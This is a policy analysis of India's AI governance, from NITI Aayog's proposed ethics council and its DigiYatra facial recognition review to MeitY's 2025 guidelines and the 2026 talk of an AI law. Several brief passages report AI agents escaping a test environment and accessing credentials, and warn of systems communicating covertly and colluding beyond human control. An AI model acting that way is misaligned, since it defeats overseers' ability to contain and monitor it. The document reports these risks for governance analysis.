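The CET would help ministries and regulators draft policies and laws, look for inconsistencies between sectors, and publish research. It would write model tender documents and ethics review procedures for others to adapt. It would also advise the states, some of which, such as Tamil Nadu and Telangana, already had AI policies or frameworks. Together with sectoral authorities, it would decide which uses counted as high-risk.

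The CET would have been purely advisory, with no power to license systems, demand companies' records or fine anyone. Satish and Syal wanted to avoid "another layer of unnecessary supervision", which was a reasonable concern because regulators for finance and health already had powers and expertise. But their whole scheme depends on the definition of high-risk AI, and they left that to a body that did not exist. They also did not settle who would appoint its members, who would pay for it, or what legal standing it would have.

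In 2020, NITI Aayog released a draft of Part 2 for consultation, titled *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*. The draft called the CET an "oversight body", although its role there was also advisory. The final version added the experts in the environment, national security and cybersecurity. It dropped both government support for the council's dealings with ministries and the council's task of representing India in international talks on AI.

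The changes to the ethics committees matter more. The draft had a model committee for public purchases of AI, with a member from the community of users. The committee would recommend whether to approve a system, be responsible for compliance throughout the system's life, and ensure that whistleblowers were protected. Part 2 replaced this with an advisory group that the government "may" form for a project, depending on the use. Its suggested members are all experts, and the text no longer mentions whistleblowers.

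MeitY's inter-ministerial group has coordinated AI policy since 2026. It is made up of government departments and regulators, whereas the CET would have included people from outside government.

### Testing the principles on DigiYatra

DigiYatra, a civil aviation ministry scheme, lets air passengers use their faces in place of paper documents. Passengers enrol through an app that keeps their identity data on their phones, and airport cameras check their faces against that record. This is one-to-one matching, like unlocking a phone. Police usually need one-to-many matching, which searches for a face in a large collection and is more prone to error. DigiYatra is voluntary, and security staff still check other passengers' documents by hand.

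NITI Aayog released its draft on the scheme in November 2022 and took comments until the end of that month. It had written the paper with the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a research organisation in Delhi. The core of the paper is a table that compares DigiYatra's own policy with each principle, which in shortened form looks like this:

| Principle | Already in DigiYatra's policy or process | Main recommendations |
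|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | An international standard for face images | An agency to set standards on bias and errors; better Indian test images |
| Equality | Help for disabled and older passengers; manual checks if the technology fails | Consent from every adult, not from a "head of the family" |
| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | Tests of suppliers' algorithms on disguised faces; a manual alternative | Standards for representative training data; a permanent manual option |
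| Privacy and security | Deletion of travel data 24 hours after departure | Fixed retention periods; an ethics committee to define security exceptions |
| Transparency | Audits by "independent teams" and government agencies | Clear rules on who the auditors are, with some from outside government |
| Accountability | A channel for complaints about airlines and travel agencies | A full complaints process with appeals; continuous monitoring |
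| Positive human values | None listed | A right to withdraw consent if new uses emerge; rules for sharing data with government agencies |

The comparison showed weaknesses in DigiYatra's policy. Under the policy, face data is to be deleted after 24 hours, but the operator can change that setting for security reasons and share passenger data with any government agency. NITI Aayog wanted such sharing to pass the test in the Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment, Puttaswamy, which requires a legal basis, a legitimate aim and proportionality.

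The paper was less demanding about bias. Suppliers had tested their algorithms on 11,157 images of 1,000 people, many of them in disguise. Such a test shows whether a system can recognise someone with a beard or a scarf, but not whether it makes more mistakes with women than with men, a difference that Indian studies had found in other facial recognition systems.

NITI Aayog was also partly judging its own work when it examined DigiYatra. In 2021 it had set up the expert committee that guided the system's design, and it had then worked with Amazon Web Services and others to run the competition to find a start-up to build it. This gave NITI Aayog inside knowledge, and it did apply the principles before the system was in wide use.

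### What changed in the final version

The final version, Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Adopting the Framework* (April 2024), has a different standing because its disclaimer states that NITI Aayog paid for the study but takes no responsibility for the findings, which are Vidhi's alone. That July, the trade site Biometric Update still credited NITI Aayog in its headline, *Digi Yatra needs more individual control over data privacy, NITI Aayog argues*.

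There is little sign that DigiYatra had adopted the recommendations by then. The 2024 table lists the same existing safeguards as the draft and repeats the advice almost word for word, but this is weak evidence because the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy may not have updated it. DigiYatra's policy already required passengers to opt in before it shared their data with businesses such as taxi firms, and the paper only recommended keeping this rule. Vidhi also noted that nobody had yet studied in depth whether the system had improved service at airports.

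Some of the wording became softer. The draft said the government "must" name an agency to publish standards for the technology, which the final version changed to "may". The largest cut was to the section on data protection. In 2022 NITI Aayog had called for a law that would protect privacy against state agencies, including the police, as well as companies. The 2024 text replaces this with one sentence saying that MeitY is working on a data protection framework. Parliament had passed the data protection act eight months earlier, so the old text needed revising, but Vidhi could have examined how far the new act met that demand. Vidhi strengthened other parts, adding that rules should settle who is liable for harm and extending most of the general advice to private users.

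### Police use

SFLC.in welcomed the 2022 draft as a contribution to the debate on facial recognition. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that NITI Aayog had failed to address the threats from police use of the technology, as MediaNama reported.

The draft warns that governments have used facial recognition to suppress protest, and that images people gave for one purpose can end up in a database for another. It also recommends that every government use pass the Puttaswamy test. But a voluntary airport scheme with a manual alternative is about the easiest case NITI Aayog could have chosen. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Leveraging Responsible Tech* counted more than 20 Indian states using facial recognition, for purposes including law enforcement. A police system in one of those states would have been a much harder case, because the people it scans have usually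 not agreed to be scanned.

NITI Aayog wrote in the paper's introduction that facial recognition should be voluntary and never become mandatory. Taken literally, that would rule out nearly all police use. But later in the paper it exempted urgent surveillance from its transparency rule, for critical security threats and for "a law-and-order situation", a phrase that could cover an ordinary protest. The 2024 version keeps both passages.

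## What NITI Aayog has said about general AI, and who handles frontier risk now

NITI Aayog has written far less about general AI than about narrow systems such as DigiYatra, which checks one face against one record. Most of what it has written is in the 2018 strategy, where it described general AI as a distant prospect but also wanted India to contribute to global research on it. MeitY now handles frontier AI. The ministry's 2025 guidelines discuss the loss of human control over AI, but the new bodies they describe have no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

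### "A long way off"

NITI Aayog illustrated the limits of narrow AI with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not have played tic-tac-toe. It defined general AI by its breadth. Nobody had yet claimed to have built such a system, and NITI Aayog wrote that most experts thought it was "a long way off", though it cited no survey or named expert.

The strategy also defines "strong" AI as having a conscious mind, and superintelligence as AI that is both general and strong and surpasses human intelligence, "if it ever does". By this definition, an unconscious system could never be superintelligent, however far it outperformed people, though it would still be dangerous if it could plan a cyberattack.

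Part 1 of the responsible AI papers has a box on definitions that limits the paper to narrow AI and expressly excludes the wider ethical implications of "Artificial General Intelligence" and "Artificial Super Intelligence". NITI Aayog gave no reason for the exclusion, which was an ordinary choice in February 2021 and not a finding that the risks were unreal. Part 2 and the facial recognition paper apply the same principles, so they have the same limit.

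The 2018 forecast now looks wrong. By late 2026 the leading general-purpose models write software, work on research problems and carry out long tasks as agents, which comes close to NITI Aayog's definition of general AI. Some have also escaped their developers' control. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) described agents that broke out of a closed test environment and accessed credentials linked to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

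### A "CERN for AI"

NITI Aayog thought general AI was far off, but listed it as a research topic for both the COREs, the proposed centres for basic research, and a "CERN for AI", an international research centre inspired by the European particle physics laboratory. The psychologist Gary Marcus had proposed such a centre at a summit in Geneva in 2017. He envied the way physicists pooled thousands of scientists and billions of dollars in tightly defined projects and shared their results with the world.

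NITI Aayog wanted the Indian government to bring the parties together, and offered to coordinate the initial funding and mandates. The money would come from governments and large American and Chinese technology companies. General AI came first among the suggested topics, followed by explainable AI, anonymisation, ethics, and AI for global problems such as health care. NITI Aayog wrote that OpenAI had "made a start" with its mission to find a path to safe artificial general intelligence. It also suggested OpenAI's charter as a model for the standards that ethics councils at Indian research centres would set.

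NITI Aayog therefore knew that some people considered the safety of general AI a serious problem, and it approved of an organisation set up to work on it. But it did not explain what could go wrong, or ask whether a centre working on general AI should publish all its results. Openness suits particle physics because its discoveries are hard to misuse, but a method that makes AI better at finding software flaws would help attackers as well as defenders.

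The proposal also underestimated the need for physical facilities. NITI Aayog argued that CERN needed a site for its particle accelerator, but an AI centre could be "nowhere and everywhere". Training the largest models now requires huge concentrations of computing power, AI's closest equivalent to an accelerator. NITI Aayog left the funding and mandate for further discussion, and MeitY's 2025 guidelines do not revive the plan. Under those guidelines, India instead takes part in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links existing national bodies.

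### Liability and the airline model

The strategy's short passage on security is the closest NITI Aayog came to a plan for AI accidents. It thought the debate on accountability was too concerned with who should pay. It wanted people to find out which component had failed and prevent a repeat, because thorough investigation of every accident had made flying relatively safe. It then suggested four rules for lawsuits:

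- Developers would pay for damage only if they had been negligent. Under the alternative, strict liability, causing the damage is enough.
- "Safe harbours" would limit the liability of developers who had taken appropriate steps to design, test, monitor and improve their products.
- Each party would pay in proportion to its responsibility. Under the alternative, joint and several liability, a victim can recover the whole sum from any one of them.
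- Nobody could sue over speculative damage or the fear of future harm alone.

These rules are reasonable for everyday failures, such as a lender's software wrongly rejecting applicants. They protect small developers from ruin and save the courts a lot of guesswork. They work much less well for rare but enormous harms, because no company could pay for the damage. Suppose a developer with assets of Rs 1,000 crore sells a system that has a 1 per cent chance of causing Rs 100,000 crore of damage. The expected damage is Rs 1,000 crore, but the developer can lose no more than its assets, so its expected loss is only Rs 10 crore. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend Rs 50 crore on a safeguard that removed the danger.

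Strict liability and negligence both have this limit. Under negligence, a court would also have the difficult task of deciding what reasonable care meant for a kind of system that nobody had built before.

The safe harbour could help more than the other three rules, because developers would have a financial reason to run rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities if the "appropriate steps" included them. But NITI Aayog did not define those steps, and if they were easy, the rule would protect companies that had done the minimum. NITI Aayog only asked developers to assess possible damage at each stage, as a form of self-regulation.

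Proportionate liability could leave Indian victims far short of full compensation. If a court found a foreign developer 70 per cent responsible for a loss of Rs 100 crore and an Indian hospital 30 per cent responsible, and the developer could not be made to pay, the victims would recover only Rs 30 crore. Joint and several liability could give them the full amount, but at the expense of a hospital that was mostly not to blame. NITI Aayog especially wanted proportionate shares where someone had used AI in an unexpected or prohibited way. That would reduce the developer's liability for deliberate misuse, which is one of the more likely routes to a very large harm. The fourth rule, on actual harm, would block any lawsuit brought before a disaster.

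Accident investigation is the most promising of the ideas, because people can learn from small failures before a large one happens. But it needs investigators with a legal right to see a company's records and a duty on companies to report what went wrong, and NITI Aayog proposed neither. It also borrowed crash investigation from aviation but not the requirement that authorities approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers.

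A defender of the 2018 rules could reply that lawsuits exist to compensate victims and regulation to prevent disasters. This is largely right, and it answers the complaint about the fourth rule. But NITI Aayog did not propose a regulator with the power to test a dangerous system or hold it back, in 2018 or in Part 2, so the strength of this reply depends on the regulation India has adopted since.

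### NITI Aayog's work in 2025 and 2026

NITI Aayog has not tried to provide that regulation itself. Its recent AI work is mostly about economic use. The Frontier Tech Hub covers emerging technologies in general rather than frontier AI in particular. NITI Aayog has also published work on AI and jobs and on AI for informal workers, and in October 2026 it published a framework for data centres.

The first two develop a subject that Part 1 treated briefly, and most foreign writing on AI ignores informal workers. But none of this work is about loss of control, dangerous capabilities or model testing. NITI Aayog now influences those questions mainly through its people and its place on other bodies' committees.

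### MeitY's governance guidelines

Two NITI Aayog fellows, Debjani Ghosh and Amlan Mohanty, sat on the committee that wrote *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) for MeitY. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, chaired the committee. It expected faster progress than NITI Aayog had in 2018. Citing a survey of AI researchers, it wrote that some experts thought AI would outperform people in fields such as scientific research within a decade.

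It nonetheless concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". Existing laws on information technology, data protection and consumer protection could deal with many of the risks, and targeted amendments could fill the gaps. Regulators would govern the uses of AI in their own sectors, not the underlying technology. Companies would start with voluntary measures, some of which might later become compulsory.

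Loss of control is one of six risk categories in the guidelines and has its own subsection. The committee wanted people to review important decisions before an AI system could cause harm. Where events move too fast for that, as in algorithmic trading, it suggested automatic circuit breakers. It also called for regular testing and audit trails, especially in critical sectors. In a separate passage on foresight, it warned that advanced systems might communicate through covert protocols and work together in ways people could not control.

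The remedies do not fully address the risks in the warning. Human review and circuit breakers suit a system that does a known job in a bank or a power grid. They offer less protection against a model that hides what it is doing, and none against one that escapes during testing at a foreign company before anyone in India has used it.

The committee's approach to evidence has a similar problem. It wanted an Indian framework for classifying risk, based on empirical evidence of harm, and told regulators to prioritize "real and present harm" or threats to life and livelihood. This is a sensible way to rank common harms, but there is no empirical evidence of harm from a catastrophe that has never happened.

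Two of the 2018 ideas reappear in a new form. The committee's "graded" liability resembles NITI Aayog's mix of proportionate shares and safe harbours, since it depends on a company's function, the level of risk and whether the company took due care. The committee also noted a Reserve Bank of India committee's proposal to tolerate "first time/one-off aberrations" in finance. It was right not to adopt this as a general rule, because the first failure of a very powerful system could be the most serious.

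The other is a national database of AI incidents, the closest the guidelines come to the way airlines learn from incidents. Companies would report confidentially and without threat of penalties, which should make them more willing to admit mistakes. But reporting would be voluntary, so a company could choose not to report its worst failure. A partial exception is that CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, already requires organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours. The committee considered this requirement to cover AI systems built into cloud platforms and critical infrastructure.

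### What the guidelines owe to the 2021 papers

The committee adapted the seven principles in its guidelines from the same Reserve Bank committee's August 2025 report, not from the seven in Part 1. Unlike those in Part 1, they are not based on constitutional morality, and one of them, "Innovation over Restraint", has no counterpart there. The guidelines' reference list includes a 2020 NITI Aayog paper on data sharing but neither of the two 2021 papers, and their preface credits the vision of "AI for All" to the Prime Minister.

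However, both sets of documents favour rules that grow stricter with risk, rely on existing regulators, and recommend sandboxes and self-regulation. They are also linked through Ravindran, who contributed to both 2021 papers with colleagues at IIT Madras, according to CeRAI, the institute's Centre for Responsible AI. Some of NITI Aayog's ideas probably reached the guidelines this way, although many other countries' frameworks contain the same ideas.

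### The new institutions and the missing council

The committee divided responsibility among several bodies:

| Body | Main role | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Group | Coordinate policy across ministries and regulators; study emerging risks | None of its own beyond issuing guidelines |
| Technology & Policy Expert Committee | Brief the group on new capabilities, risks and foreign policy | None |
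| AI Safety Institute | Test AI systems, draft standards, advise government and industry | None listed |
| Sectoral regulators | Make and enforce rules in their own industries | Binding powers under existing laws |

The principal scientific adviser would chair the governance group, and NITI Aayog would be a member. The inter-ministerial group MeitY set up in 2026 appears to be the same body under a longer name.

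The AI Safety Institute, part of the IndiaAI Mission, works most closely on frontier risk. It is meant to act as a hub for partner institutions and to represent India in the international network. The guidelines do not give it the power to demand access to a model, investigate a company or delay a release. Nor can the guidelines forbid anything by themselves. The Press Information Bureau (2025) stated in December that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", but the same statement leaves enforcement to the sectoral regulators. A general-purpose model that belongs to no single sector could end up with no regulator responsible for it.

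It is also doubtful that the institute does much testing. On 1 October 2026 the Hindustan Times published an opinion piece headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), almost a year after the guidelines had described one as "recently established". *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) is better evidence, because Ravindran chaired the guidelines committee. It called India's governance architecture thoughtful but said the country still needed experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". It also called for tiered access rules and mandatory incident reporting, whereas ten months earlier Ravindran's committee had only wanted to encourage companies to report.

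No single body does all the work that Satish and Syal proposed for a Council for Ethics and Technology. The safety institute does the research and much of the work on standards, the expert committee advises on policy, and the governance group looks for inconsistencies between sectors. The expertise listed for the expert committee is in technology, law and policy, public administration, and national security, with no place reserved for civil society, which the council was to include. The guidelines also do not assign anyone the council's proposed work on ethics review or model tender documents. However, the safety institute has a mandate to test AI systems, which was not part of the council's proposed role.

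### From the February summit to talk of a law

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The series began in Britain in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, which focused mainly on frontier risk, and the new name reflected a wider agenda. Also in February 2026, PIB issued an official summary of the guidelines that gave priority to "innovation over restraint" and described AI as a catalyst for inclusive growth.

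In July a junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, set out India's position at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva. According to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), he said the summit had reflected the principles of human oversight, human rights and preventing misuse. But he said developing countries had to close their "glaring capacity gaps" before they could take a meaningful part in AI governance. He cited the national AI strategy alongside the 2025 guidelines, so the government was still presenting NITI Aayog's approach abroad eight years after the strategy came out.

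The government's tone changed in the autumn, after a series of incidents with AI agents. On 8 October, the digital minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper and said the "time has come" to regulate AI (Business Today, *‘Time has come’*, 2026). On 23 October he went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). This reversed the guidelines' main legal conclusion in less than a year.

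It is unclear whether such a law would cover frontier models. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that Vaishnaw called safety the most important subject of the consultation paper, but the danger he described was deepfakes. The consultation paper is now overdue.

### Present harms or frontier risk

India has a good case for dealing with present harms and access first. It mostly uses models that foreign companies build, so Indian rules on training would have little effect on the most dangerous work and could burden local startups. Fake videos and biased decisions already hurt people in India, and many citizens and small firms have little access to useful AI. Chetan Mangalwedhe, the founder of a technology company, told Business Standard that rules should be voluntary for models but binding for their use in areas such as hiring, credit and public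 services. He would change his view if an Indian lab began training at frontier scale, or if a system used in India caused systemic harm.

The second condition is the weak point because it is met only after harm has occurred. A foreign model can also damage Indian infrastructure without any Indian company deploying it. The government seems to recognise this. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported that in July the government was negotiating with the United States for access to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, to test the security of critical digital systems. Having to negotiate for defensive tools gives India a strong reason to develop its own ability to evaluate models.

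In the same Business Standard article, Srinivas Padmanabhuni, an AI testing specialist and chief technology officer of AiEnsured, argued for an independent regulator that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay unsafe releases. His profession would gain from compulsory testing, but the regulator would have powers that the current institutions lack. It would also help with present harms, since he wanted tests to cover Indian languages, accents, caste and religion, which foreign developers may neglect.

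The two men disagree less than their positions suggest. Mangalwedhe also thought India's immediate priority was the ability to test AI systems independently, rather than another set of principles. They differ over whether the testers should be able to compel a developer to cooperate. For a foreign company, that power would probably have to depend on India's control over access to its market, one of the few forms of leverage it has over frontier developers.
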